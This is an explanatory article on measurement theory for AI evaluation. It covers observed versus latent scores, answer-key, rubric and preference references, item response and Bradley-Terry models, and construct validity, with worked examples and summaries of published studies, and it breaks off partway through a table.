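# Measurement Theory for AI Evaluation: Observed Scores, Latent Constructs, and Objective or Subjective References

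## What an evaluation measures and what it checks answers against

AI evaluation means testing AI systems to find out how they behave and to help people decide whether and how to use them. An evaluator gives a system a set of tasks or questions, called items, and scores its outputs. Developers use the scores to decide whether a model is ready for release, buyers to choose between products, and regulators to look for dangers. Measurement theory is the study of how observations like these can support claims about a property that nobody can observe directly, such as a pupil's grasp of algebra. Psychologists, education researchers and statisticians built much of it for tests that people take, and researchers now apply it to AI evaluation.

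In any AI evaluation, the evaluator chooses what quantity to report and what to compare the outputs with. The quantity can be the score itself or something inferred from scores, such as an ability. The standard that outputs are compared with is called the reference.

Suppose a parent tells a chatbot that their two-month-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C, and asks whether to wait until morning. The chatbot replies that a fever at this age needs a doctor's assessment straight away, and lists the signs that call for an ambulance. An evaluator could score the model's advice in at least four ways:

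- Against an answer key. The evaluator recasts the question as multiple choice (wait until morning, treat the fever at home, book an appointment this week, have the baby seen now), and a script checks whether the model picked the last option. The score is 1 or 0.
- By a rubric, which is a list of written criteria. Doctors decide in advance that a reply earns 5 points for sending the parent to a doctor at once and 2 for listing warning signs, and loses 4 for suggesting home treatment alone. A grader reads the reply and adds up the points.
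- By a preference. A doctor reads the reply next to one from another model and picks the better of the two. The score is a win or a loss.
- With no reference at all. The evaluator counts the words, or puts the question in ten different wordings and records how often the advice changes.

An answer's score against a key can disagree with human preference. A correct but curt reply matches the key, yet people may prefer a warmer one. *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer* reports a similar disagreement among 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries, who used an evaluation platform called MOOVE to make 18,685 blinded choices between answers from 13 clinical language models. The platform also collected ratings on several criteria from −2 to +2, where a negative number marked an answer as unsafe, misleading or inadequate. Some models that clinicians often preferred still gave clinically deficient answers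 at substantial rates. This can happen because a preference only ranks two answers, so a clinician can prefer the better of two bad ones.

The order of the models can change too. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* summarises a study in *Nature Medicine* in which Google's Gemini came first on US medical licensing questions, which have an answer key, with 97.4%. On open-ended medical conversations, which graders mark by rubric, OpenAI's GPT led with 88.0% and Gemini reached 79.3%. Gemini's lead over OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool, was 7.8 points on the exam and 16.7 on the conversations. These results are weaker evidence about references than the MOOVE result, because the tasks changed along with the scoring, and a model may simply be better at exams than at conversation.

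### The two choices, and how evaluators usually make them

In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) name both choices and give each a fixed set of values. They surveyed more than 125 papers because the word "evaluation" had come to cover very different work. For example, they note that the EU's AI Act uses it both for measuring capabilities and for identifying risks.

The "measurement" dimension has two values. An evaluation can report observations, such as "System X scored 80% on this benchmark". Or it can explicitly model constructs, the underlying factors that explain the behaviour, to support conclusions such as "System X has low arithmetic capability".

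The "reference" dimension has four categories. With an objective reference, the evaluator compares the output with a set value, such as a correct answer. A program that runs the model's code and checks the result also counts as an objective reference. A rubric is used for outputs that can't be checked against a single value, and a person or an AI system may apply it. A subjective reference is somebody's feedback or judgement, including preferences and moral values. It may come from people at the time of the test, or from an automated system that encodes their judgements, such as a reward model, which developers train to predict what people will like. The fourth category is for evaluations that have no reference.

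An evaluation's reference is different from its grader. A language model that marks essays against a doctor's checklist is an automated judge applying a rubric. If the same model is asked which of two essays people would like more, its answer substitutes for a subjective reference, namely people's own preferences.

Burden and colleagues sorted the papers into six paradigms, groups that share goals, methods and assumptions. The table gives the typical values for each.

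| Paradigm | What the work looks like | Measurement | Reference | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Standard test sets for comparing systems | Observed | Objective | 57% |
| Exploratory | Tests of a specific hypothesis about behaviour | Observed | No typical value | 14% |
| Construct-oriented | Inference of abilities or traits, often with ideas from psychology | Latent | No typical value | 12% |
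| Evals | Safety testing, often by people who try to provoke harmful outputs | Observed | Subjective | 10% |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | Bounds or guarantees on behaviour, for example in self-driving cars | Observed | Objective | 7.9% |
| Real-world impact | Trials of AI systems in use, often with people working alongside them | Observed | Subjective or rubric | 3.2% |

"Latent" here describes a quantity that a statistical model infers from many responses rather than one observed directly. "No typical value" means that the dimension did not help to characterise the group, though the papers may still have had a reference. The shares total about 104% because a few papers belong to two paradigms and count twice.

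In five of the six groups, the typical paper reports only what it observed. Burden and colleagues note that benchmark results reported this way depend on the particular distribution of items in the test. Measurements of constructs can be more reliable when the items change and more applicable to real use. They also take more work, because researchers have to model the ability mathematically, and most of the available theories describe human minds and may not fit a language model.

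The percentages, including the 57%, describe the survey team's collection of papers and are only a rough guide to the field. The team aimed for a representative set, but favoured the last five years and deliberately looked for evaluations that differed from one another. They also warn that the boundaries between some categories are unclear, and that raters can disagree when they assign values to a paper or place it in a paradigm. The classification is itself a measurement that uses the raters' judgement as its reference.

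The two choices are logically independent, though the table might suggest otherwise. By custom, keys go with percentages and other kinds of reference go with latent quantities. On Stanford HAI's *MedArena*, a platform for comparing language models on medical questions, clinicians choose "Model A", "Model B", "Tie" or "Neither". By the spring of 2025 the project had collected over 1,200 preferences from more than 300 clinicians. The team uses these preferences, a subjective reference, to compute both observed scores and latent quantities. The observed scores are win rates. The latent quantities are Bradley-Terry ratings, which give each model a strength on the assumption that the gap between two strengths determines how often one model beats the other.

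Answers graded against a key can yield either an observed score or an estimate of a latent ability. Most benchmarks report the percentage of answers that are correct. A psychometrician can instead fit a model to the same right and wrong answers, estimate each item's difficulty and each test-taker's ability, and report the ability. So a reader can't tell from the word "latent" what the outputs were checked against, or from the existence of a key what the headline number represents.

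### Constructs, operationalisation and error

A construct is the property that an evaluation is meant to measure, such as coding ability, harmfulness, or the safety of medical advice. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is hard for the same reason as measuring democracy or media bias. The concepts are abstract, people disagree about what they mean, and evaluators can measure them only through other things they can observe.

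They propose separating two steps that AI researchers often treat as one. The evaluator first narrows a broad idea to an explicit definition of which observable things count, then operationalises that definition by turning it into instruments such as annotation guidelines, classifiers and rules for adding up scores. Their running example is text that demeans social groups. To define this, an evaluator might choose particular groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and particular linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. The amount of demeaning text in an output is then defined as the number of times these patterns occur. To operationalise the definition, the evaluator has to decide who will do the counting (sociolinguists, members of the groups, or crowdworkers), write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and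 run pilot studies.

Separating the steps shows where a fault lies. If the patterns leave out common slurs, the definition is wrong, and better-trained annotators won't fix it. If annotators misread the guidelines, the definition may still be fine. Separating the steps also has a practical benefit, according to Wallach and colleagues, because people affected by a system can critique a written definition, but few of them can critique a classifier.

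The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes an instrument's indications, or readings, from measurement outcomes, which are claims about the thing measured and usually include an estimate of uncertainty. It counts the marks on a multiple-choice questionnaire as indications. "The model picked the keyed option on 83 of 100 items" is therefore an indication, while "The model gives parents safe advice" is an outcome. Even with a careful instrument, inferring the outcome from the indication requires assumptions about the items, the answer key and the parents.

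The classical way to write down what can go wrong is

X = T + E

where X is the observed score, T is the average score over endless repetitions of the same measurement, and E is the deviation on one occasion. Take a bathroom scale. Somebody who weighs exactly 70 kg steps on it five times and reads 71.8, 72.1, 72.0, 72.3 and 71.8. The readings average 72.0. If that is also the long-run average, then T is 72.0, and on the fourth weighing E is +0.3.

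Textbooks call T the "true score", but the name is misleading because T includes systematic error, which in this example makes it 2 kg too high. The scatter of a few hundred grams is random error. Averaging a thousand weighings would remove almost all the random error, but the average would still be about 2 kg too high.

Reliability is the extent to which scores stay the same across repeated measurements with different items, raters or runs. Validity is the extent to which evidence supports the interpretation placed on a score. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) follows a common social science convention that ties random error to reliability and systematic error to validity. The convention is useful, but validity covers more than bias. For example, a perfectly calibrated scale is still a poor measure of physical fitness, because it measures weight.

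AI evaluations have both random and systematic errors. A language model may answer the same item differently from one run to the next, and a rater may score the same reply differently when tired. These errors are random, and more runs or more raters will reduce them. The style of an answer can cause systematic error by shifting scores in the same direction every time. In a Stanford University presentation on why clinicians prefer one model to another, the answers they preferred had a median length of 4,385 characters, compared with 3,725 for the answers they did not prefer. When the researchers adjusted the ratings for style, they found that bold text and lists were significant influences, and length less so. Adding more clinicians with the same tastes would have made the results more precise without removing this bias.

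Whether that tilt is an error depends on the construct, so evaluators must define the construct before they can identify the errors in a score. If the evaluation is meant to measure which answers clinicians like, their preference for lists is part of what it measures. If it is meant to measure the quality of the medical advice, and the lists add nothing to the advice, that preference is systematic error.

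### Three meanings of "objective"

People often call scores from an answer key objective and ratings subjective, and trust the ratings less. Douglas (2004), in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, distinguishes eight meanings of "objective" and argues that none reduces to another. She observes that calling a result objective in any of these senses is a way of urging others to trust it. Three of the meanings matter most for evaluation.

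One kind of objectivity is scoring without discretion. Douglas calls this procedural objectivity, meaning that the outcome is the same whoever carries out the procedure. Her example is a multiple-choice test "once the key is made", but somebody had to use judgement to make the key. Douglas's point is that a rigid procedure removes the grader's personal values and leaves in place the values that went into its design. In the fever example, the key gives no credit for "book an appointment this week" because whoever wrote it decided that a missed infection is much worse than a needless trip to hospital. That decision is probably right, but it is a value judgement, and every later run of the script repeats it.

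Procedures that leave no room for discretion are appealing partly because strangers can accept the results without trusting one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* draws on the historian Theodore Porter, who argued that officials turned to numbers and fixed rules when they lacked the standing for others to take their experts' judgement on trust. This may help explain why so much of AI evaluation uses benchmarks with answer keys, since competing companies have good reason to doubt each other's graders.

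A property can also be objective in the sense that it exists regardless of what anyone thinks of it. A room may feel hot to one person and cold to another, but its temperature is the same for both. Realists about measurement hold that measuring means estimating properties of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these can include mental properties, as long as they do not depend on the measurers' beliefs, conventions or methods. A patient's pain can therefore be objective in this sense, even though people usually measure it by asking the patient.

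The remaining sense is agreement between observers, which Douglas calls concordant objectivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a day in Durham that an average local might call really hot and an average Mexican very cold, although both will accept that it was 21°C. But a whole group can share an illusion, or share values that lead everyone to overlook the same thing, and somebody has to decide who is competent to belong to the group. Douglas also observes that agreement is more impressive when people reach it by their own judgement than when strict rules steer them to it. This matters for rubric design because detailed instructions can raise agreement between raters without bringing them any closer to the truth.

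A score can be objective in one of these senses but not in the others. For example, an exam question might ask for the best next treatment when experienced doctors are evenly divided on the answer. The answer key lists one option, so a script can mark responses consistently and without discretion. But the doctors don't agree on that option, and there may be no single best treatment.

Whether the baby in the earlier example has a bacterial infection is an objective fact that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. But three doctors who examine the baby before the laboratory results arrive must use their discretion, and they may well reach different conclusions. Their ratings of an objective property would then be supported by neither agreement nor a fixed procedure.

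Or suppose that ten raters, given no instructions, all prefer the same reply because it sounds kind and confident. Each rater used discretion, even though they all agreed. The evaluation has measured these ten people's preference well, but their agreement does not show that the reply is the better medical advice.

When an evaluator says that a benchmark has an objective reference, this means only that nobody exercises discretion during grading. Showing that the scores track a real property requires other evidence. One source is what Douglas calls convergent objectivity, where different routes lead to the same result, as when a birdwatcher identifies a species by its colouring and then by its song. This evidence is stronger when the routes are more independent. If a model does well on an answer key, on a rubric and in doctors' preferences, that is good evidence if different people produced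 the three references, but much weaker evidence if the same few doctors produced all of them.

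## From observed scores to latent abilities

A percentage on a benchmark describes how one model did on one set of items. If the evaluator drew the items at random from a larger pool, the percentage also estimates how the model would do on the rest of that pool. By itself, the percentage is not enough to predict how the model would do on other kinds of items or which individual items it will get right.

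A percentage can also change a lot while the model stays the same. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of about 3,800 questions that mainly require knowledge of the natural sciences. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct answered 62% of them correctly. If an evaluator repeated the 699 hardest questions 500 times, the model's accuracy would drop below 40%. That repetition is artificial, but developers regularly lower percentages in the same way when they replace an old benchmark with a harder one.

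To treat a score as a measure of an ability, an evaluator must assume that a single property of the model drives success on all the items, and that the items differ in how much of that property they require. Item response theory, which psychometricians developed for educational tests, expresses these assumptions as equations, so evaluators can test them against data.

### The Rasch model

The simplest of these equations bears the name of the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. It gives each test-taker one number, an ability θ (theta), and each item one number, a difficulty β (beta). The probability of a correct answer is

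P = σ(θ − β)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. To use the equation, first subtract the difficulty from the ability. If the result is 0, the test-taker has a 50% chance of success. A gap of +1 gives 73%, +2 gives 88% and +3 gives 95%. Negative gaps mirror these, so −1 gives 27% and −2 gives 12%.

A model can score lower than another despite having higher ability if its benchmark is harder. Suppose one developer reports that model A scored 88% on its benchmark, and another reports that model B scored 50% on a different one. The Rasch model predicts these scores if A has an ability of 1 and took items of difficulty −1, while B has an ability of 2 and took items of difficulty 2. The table shows what would happen if both models took both sets of items.

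| | Items of difficulty −1 | Items of difficulty 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (θ = 1) | 88% | 27% |
| Model B (θ = 2) | 95% | 50% |

B leads by 7 percentage points on the easy items and by 23 on the hard ones, although the difference in ability is the same. Their odds of success, P / (1 − P), differ by the same factor on both sets. In the Rasch model these odds equal e^(θ − β). On the easy items A's odds are 7.4 to 1 and B's are 20.1 to 1. On the hard items they are 0.37 to 1 and 1 to 1. B's odds are about 2.7 times A's in both cases, because dividing the two expressions cancels the difficulty and leaves e^(2 − 1). If the model holds, a comparison between two test-takers therefore doesn't depend on which items the evaluator used, which Rasch regarded as the model's main attraction.

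In practice, nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance. The evaluator starts from a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each model and a column for each item, and searches for the abilities and difficulties that make those answers most probable. This works only if both models answered some of the same items, or if other models took both tests. Without that overlap, the figures 88% and 50% would fit equally well if the two benchmarks were equally hard and A were the better model. The scale's zero point is a convention, since adding 5 to every ability and difficulty changes none of the predictions.

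When all the models answer all the items, the Rasch model ranks them in the same order as their percentages of correct answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, notes that the number of correct answers is "sufficient" in the Rasch model, meaning that it contains all the information the answers provide about ability. Two models with 60 correct answers out of 100 get the same estimate, even if one of them failed easy items and solved hard ones. A latent score is therefore most useful for comparing models that took different tests.

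A measurement model with a single latent ability can fail when some items need arithmetic and others need knowledge of law, because one number won't describe an AI system that is good at only one of them. The measurement model also assumes that, once a test-taker's ability is known, success on one item carries no further information about success on another. Five questions about the same passage break this assumption, and so do items that leaked into an AI system's training data.

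### What the two-parameter model adds

The Rasch model assumes that all items separate strong from weak test-takers equally sharply. The two-parameter model drops this assumption by giving each item a discrimination α (alpha) as well:

P = σ(α(θ − β))

A large α makes the probability of a correct answer rise steeply as ability passes the item's difficulty. For multiple-choice items, a three-parameter version adds a minimum probability to account for guessing, which would be 25% with four options.

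The research group Epoch AI uses the two-parameter equation for its Epoch Capabilities Index, with whole benchmarks in place of single items. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty (145.4 on the index) but different slopes (0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI). A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

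With the extra parameter, which benchmark is harder can depend on the model's ability. ARC-AGI is the harder benchmark for the model at 140 and the easier one for the model at 150. The number of correct answers is also no longer a sufficient statistic for ability, because a correct answer on a steep item counts for more than one on a shallow item. Two models with the same percentage on the same test can therefore get different ability estimates. The extra parameter often improves the fit to the data, but the evaluator has to explain to the lower-ranked developer why some correct answers counted for less than others.

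### The same equation for preferences

A preference has no item difficulty, but it does have an opponent. The Bradley-Terry model, which the MedArena team uses for clinicians' choices, puts the opponent's strength where the Rasch model has the difficulty:

P(B beats A) = σ(θ_B − θ_A)

With strengths of 2 for B and 1 for A, raters should prefer B in 73% of comparisons. The Rasch model gives the same probability for test items. When A and B from the earlier example answer the same item and exactly one of them gets it right, that one is B with probability 73%, whatever the item's difficulty. An answer key can thus be seen as a source of pairwise comparisons, with a winner whenever only one of the two is correct.

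Here θ is a model's strength as judged by particular raters on particular prompts, which may not be its medical ability. The equation's predictions can also be wrong. For example, if B beats A 73% of the time and C beats B 73% of the time, the equation predicts that C will beat A 88% of the time. No set of strengths fits circular preferences, where B usually beats A, C usually beats B, and A usually beats C.

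### Test information and saturated benchmarks

Test information measures how precisely a set of items can locate an ability. In the Rasch model, one item contributes

I(θ) = P(1 − P)

and the contributions add up across items. The contribution is largest, at 0.25, when the test-taker has a 50% chance of success. At 99% it is about 0.01, because almost everyone at that level gets the item right and one more correct answer reveals very little.

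The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred items that a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly give a total of 25 and a standard error of 0.2. A hundred items at 99% give a total of about 1 and a standard error of about 1.0, which is as large as the difference between models A and B. It would take around 2,500 items at 99% to match the precision of the hundred at 50%. This standard error includes only the randomness in answers that the equation describes. It excludes variation between graders, which reliability studies estimate separately.

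Easy benchmarks barely separate strong models. Two models with abilities of 2 and 3 should score 99.3% and 99.8% on items of difficulty −3, an expected gap of less than half a question on a 100-item test. On items of difficulty 2.5, they should score 38% and 62%. A tie at the top of a saturated benchmark is therefore very weak evidence that the models are equally good. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

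Items that are far too hard are just as uninformative. This is a problem for new benchmarks, on which few models have done well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) warns that its method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most of their scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve. Epoch AI's current index includes a model only if at least four of the model's scores fall between 10% and 90%.

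Adaptive testing uses the same principle. After each answer, a program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the item that would be most informative next. Stanford AIMS Lab cites a study in which 50 questions per benchmark led to decisions roughly as accurate as those from full-scale evaluation, with 99.9% fewer queries. The program needs estimates of the items' difficulty beforehand, so a new benchmark still requires a trial run on a varied group of models. Preference comparisons are likewise most informative when the two models are evenly matched, which is why the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena pairs models with similar ratings.

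### What kind of thing is a latent variable?

An evaluator can fit all these equations without deciding what θ is. Philosophers, psychologists and statisticians disagree about that, and their answers lead to different interpretations of a statement such as "this model has high reasoning ability".

The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that a concept means no more than the operations people carry out to measure it. This view, operationalism, implies that length measured by ruler and length measured by light signal are strictly two concepts whose values happen to agree. Reasoning ability would likewise mean the score on a particular benchmark, and every new benchmark would define a new ability. Operationalism discourages inflated claims, but it also implies that a benchmark cannot measure reasoning badly. Evaluators need to be able to say that one does,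 for example when a model has memorised the answers.

In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden defended the realist and causal view that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. A thermometer meets this condition because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. Truong and Koyejo adopt the same condition for AI evaluation in the textbook *AI Measurement Science*. "Reasoning ability" must then refer to a real property that differs between models and causes some of them to solve more problems.

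A good statistical fit can't establish that a general ability explains the scores. Truong and Koyejo point out that substantively different causal structures can produce the same responses. For instance, an AI model that learns arithmetic may get better at physics and economics because problems in both subjects contain arithmetic. Scores in all three subjects would then rise together without any general ability behind them. Network models describe data as direct links of this kind between items, and it can be hard to distinguish them from latent-variable models by fit.

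Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden cautioned in a 2003 article that a variable that explains differences between people need not correspond to any process inside one person. Similarly, a factor that explains differences between a thousand language models may not correspond to a mechanism in any of them. Researchers would have to intervene on a model to find out, perhaps by altering the internal circuits that seem to produce the ability and checking whether the expected scores change.

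The statistician David Hand drew a different distinction, between representational and pragmatic measurement. In representational measurement, the numbers represent relations between objects. If one stone outweighs another on a balance, it gets the larger number, and two stones weighed together get the sum of their separate numbers. In pragmatic measurement, the procedure both defines and measures the quantity, and people judge the result by its usefulness. For example, to calculate an Apgar score, a midwife or doctor gives a newborn 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and colour, and adds them up. The total helps staff see which babies need attention, whether or not it reflects a single underlying property. Hand thought that most measurements mix the two kinds.

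Much AI measurement is pragmatic, even when its vocabulary suggests otherwise. Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot fully capture a model's capabilities. They use one for simplicity, and defend it by pointing out that the results agree with expert assessments and earlier research. On this pragmatic view, a reasoning score has to predict something people care about, but it doesn't need to correspond to a part of the model.

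Psychometricians also distinguish reflective from formative models by the direction of causation. In a reflective model the construct causes the indicators, as an infection causes both a fever and a fast pulse. In a formative model the indicators make up the construct, as income, education and occupation make up socioeconomic status, so a pay rise raises a person's status rather than resulting from it.

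The difference affects how to build and interpret a composite score. If reasoning ability is reflective, its indicators should correlate, and removing one benchmark out of twenty makes the estimate a little less precise without changing its meaning. A law firm might instead average scores on contract analysis, arithmetic and scheduling because its staff need all three. This index is formative, so the three scores needn't correlate, and removing one changes what the index measures. The firm should defend its choice of tasks and weights, and shouldn't fit a Rasch model, which assumes that one underlying ability produces all three scores.

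### Whether latent scores predict better

On both the realist and pragmatic views, a latent score should predict or explain something better than raw scores do. Three studies of AI systems test this in different ways.

Ho and colleagues estimated the capability of 179 models by fitting a two-parameter curve to 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. A typical model had no score on most of the benchmarks. They then used these estimates to predict each model's time horizon, the evaluation group METR's measure of how long people need for tasks that the model can complete at a set success rate. They fitted a straight line between estimated capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. Estimated capability gave an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the science benchmark GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks with enough data.

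Six individual benchmarks correlated more strongly with time horizon than the latent score did, including FrontierMath at 0.97, but none of the six had more than 13 data points, and high correlations can easily arise by chance in samples that small. A more serious limitation is that newer models have both higher capability estimates and longer time horizons, so almost anything that rises over time would correlate with both. The study shows that pooling many benchmarks is better than relying on a typical one, but it doesn't establish that θ is a real property.

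The largest comparison is in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026). It uses the results of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles in logic, language and common sense. Kearns withheld one subtask at a time and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the bottom 80% of scores on the withheld subtask to fit the relation between those scores and the estimated abilities, and tested how well it predicted the top 20%.

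Predictions from model size alone had an average squared error of 3.561. Principal component analysis, which compresses the scores into a few dimensions without accounting for measurement error, reduced this to 1.473. Kearns's "structured capabilities" model, which infers latent factors, accounts for measurement error and includes model size, reduced it to 1.156 and had the lowest error on 12 of the 19 subtasks.

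The difference between 1.473 and 1.156 was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask on temporal sequences. The experiment does support the claim that performance on other subtasks predicts performance on a new one much better than model size does. It does not settle whether part of each score should be treated as error.

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rate what each item demands instead of inferring its difficulty from how often models fail. They wrote 18 rubrics that rate how much logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of the natural sciences, for example, an item requires, on a scale from 0 to 5+. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people. A model's ability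 on each scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items where no other demand is higher.

Comparing a model's ability with the demands of each test item can explain results that look contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the hard half of OlymMATH, although all four supposedly test reasoning. Its ability in quantitative reasoning was 4.5. A typical GSM8K item requires level 2, and a hard OlymMATH item requires level 4 or 5. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easy OlymMATH items but more scientific knowledge.

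Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each of 15 language models to estimate the model's chance of success on an item from the item's demand levels and how easy its answer is to guess. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the program gives a higher chance of success to an item the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Random estimates would score 0.5. The programs averaged 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of the training data, and 0.75 when entire benchmarks were left out. A fine-tuned language model that read the question text also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but it fell to 0.79 on new tasks and lower still on new benchmarks.

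The paper also compares these figures with average accuracy, which scores 0.5 because it assigns every item the same chance of success and so can't rank them. That makes it too weak a baseline. The fine-tuned model is a fair one, and the demand levels predict better than it does on unfamiliar material, which is the more important test. But these predictions used the items' demands as inputs, not the 18 ability scores. The result is therefore strong evidence that the rubrics identify what makes items hard, but it supports the ability profiles only indirectly.

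### Whether the score deserves its name

A latent score can predict well even when it is labeled as the wrong ability. Researchers usually check the label in two ways, both of which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists as forms of construct validity. A test should correlate with other tests of the same construct (convergent validity) and less strongly with tests of different constructs (discriminant validity).

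Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied both checks to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks into four capability concepts and seven safety concepts, based on what their creators said they measured, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Two benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, because a reasoning benchmark often correlated as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with other reasoning benchmarks.

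BBQ is a set of questions about social bias, and its accuracy score is often the only bias measure that companies report when they release a model. Model rankings on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. So a company that reports high BBQ accuracy may mostly be showing that its model reasons well.

These results make it unclear whether reasoning benchmarks measure a distinct ability. Models that do well on them share something that also seems to help on knowledge benchmarks. Reasoning and knowledge could still be separate abilities, since developers tend to improve both at once, and correlations can't easily distinguish abilities that always rise together. Zhou and colleagues read the benchmark items and reached a similar conclusion. Under their thresholds, none of the 20 benchmarks measured only what its creators claimed. For example, the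 items in MedCalcBench, which tests medical calculations, vary mainly in how much attention it takes to find the relevant facts in a patient's notes.

Labels are even riskier when the data are a model's statements about itself. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 language models a 300-item questionnaire about their own habits, such as refusing ambiguous requests or adding disclaimers, and repeated each item 30 times. The answers grouped into five factors: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. The answers were stable across repetitions and highly consistent within each factor, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least .930 (the maximum is 1).

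This instrument is excellent by the internal standards of psychometrics. But when 151 people rated samples of the models' actual replies on the same five traits, self-reports and ratings correlated only .09 on average. Noise in the ratings can't explain this, because they were reliable enough to allow correlations of .55 to .78. The correlation was −.14 for guardedness, the trait people rated most consistently. It was highest for verbosity, at .40, but self-reported verbosity correlated only .12 with the number of words the models wrote.

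The questionnaire measured something consistently, probably how models describe themselves. Even these self-descriptions may depend on the wording. When Contreras replaced direct statements with short scenarios on the same topics, the new ranking of the models was unrelated to the original. A developer who wants to know whether a model is cautious should watch it handle risky requests.

### Objections to latent scores for AI

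There is some evidence that theories of the human mind may not fit language models. Kearns reports that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac tried to sort the benchmark results of 591 language models into the abilities of Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the leading account of human cognition, but couldn't find an acceptable fit. Kearns adds that language models, unlike people, can memorise millions of leaked test items, and that scaling laws can predict their scores from their size.

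One reply is to derive the constructs from AI behaviour. Contreras did this, but the gap between self-report and behaviour persisted, so borrowed human vocabulary can't be the whole problem. Zhou and colleagues instead keep human concepts but drop the assumption that they correlate as they do in people. They count two capabilities as distinct if many tasks could conceivably need a lot of one and little of the other, and they test the resulting scales by prediction. This seems the better reply because it treats a human label as a testable hypothesis about which tasks will be hard for a model.

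The objection that the factors depend on which models the researcher includes is harder to answer. The ADeLe Team, which developed the demand rubrics, notes that one study of language models found three factors, another found one and a third found two. Factor analysis detects only differences between models, so if every model in a sample can write grammatical English, no grammar factor appears, even though all the models have the ability. Adding weaker models may reveal one. This matters little for human populations, which change slowly, but the population of AI models turns over within months. The available models are also a biased sample, since companies may release only those that tested well.

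The ADeLe Team makes the same criticism of the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose scale depends on the models and benchmarks in the data. Epoch AI fixes two points by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but the other scores can still change when new results are added. These changes hardly matter for a chart of progress, but they would matter a great deal if a law applied to every model above a fixed score.

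Abilities on the demand scales don't shift in this way, because each model's estimate uses only its own answers. But they do depend on conventions the designers chose. The rubrics define the levels, and the curve that yields each ability includes an artificial point at level 20, where success is set to zero. That point has half of the total weight. Depending on these conventions is better than depending on other models if evaluators agree on the conventions and keep to them.

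The last objection is that a general ability factor may just measure model size. In Ilić and Gignac's data, one general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in scores. In an earlier study of 29 models, the largest factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Kearns found a factor that explained 72% of the subtasks' shared variance and also tracked size, and concluded that it was a proxy for scale.

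In the thesis, the dominant factor split into two of similar importance once Kearns converted the accuracies to a logistic scale, whether or not the statistical model included size. Much of the factor's dominance may instead have come from treating equal gaps in percentages as equal differences in ability, a mistake that the Rasch model corrects.

A correlation with model size isn't damaging in itself, either. If larger models really are more capable, a good measure of capability should correlate with size, just as a good reading test gives higher scores to older children. The objection would succeed if size fully explained the correlations between subtasks, but in Kearns's data the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48 after controlling for size.

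## How consistency is measured and what improves it

A percentage of correct answers or an estimated ability is of little use if repeating the evaluation would give a very different number. An evaluation and its repeat commonly differ in the items, the raters, the wording of the prompts, and the answers the model happens to give. How much each difference matters depends partly on the reference.

### Where inconsistency comes from

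An answer key removes variation between raters at grading time, but the score still depends on which items were chosen. In the fever example, a question about a rash might have given a different result. If doctors grade by rubric, the score also depends on which doctor grades. Raters usually have even more freedom when they state preferences, because nobody has told them what to look for.

| Source of inconsistency | Answer key | Rubric | Preference | No reference (such as a word count) |
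|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Choice of rater | Removed | Present, though the criteria limit it | Present, with fewer limits | Removed |
| Wording of prompts | Affects the model | Affects the model and any automated judge | Affects the model and any automated judge | Affects the model |
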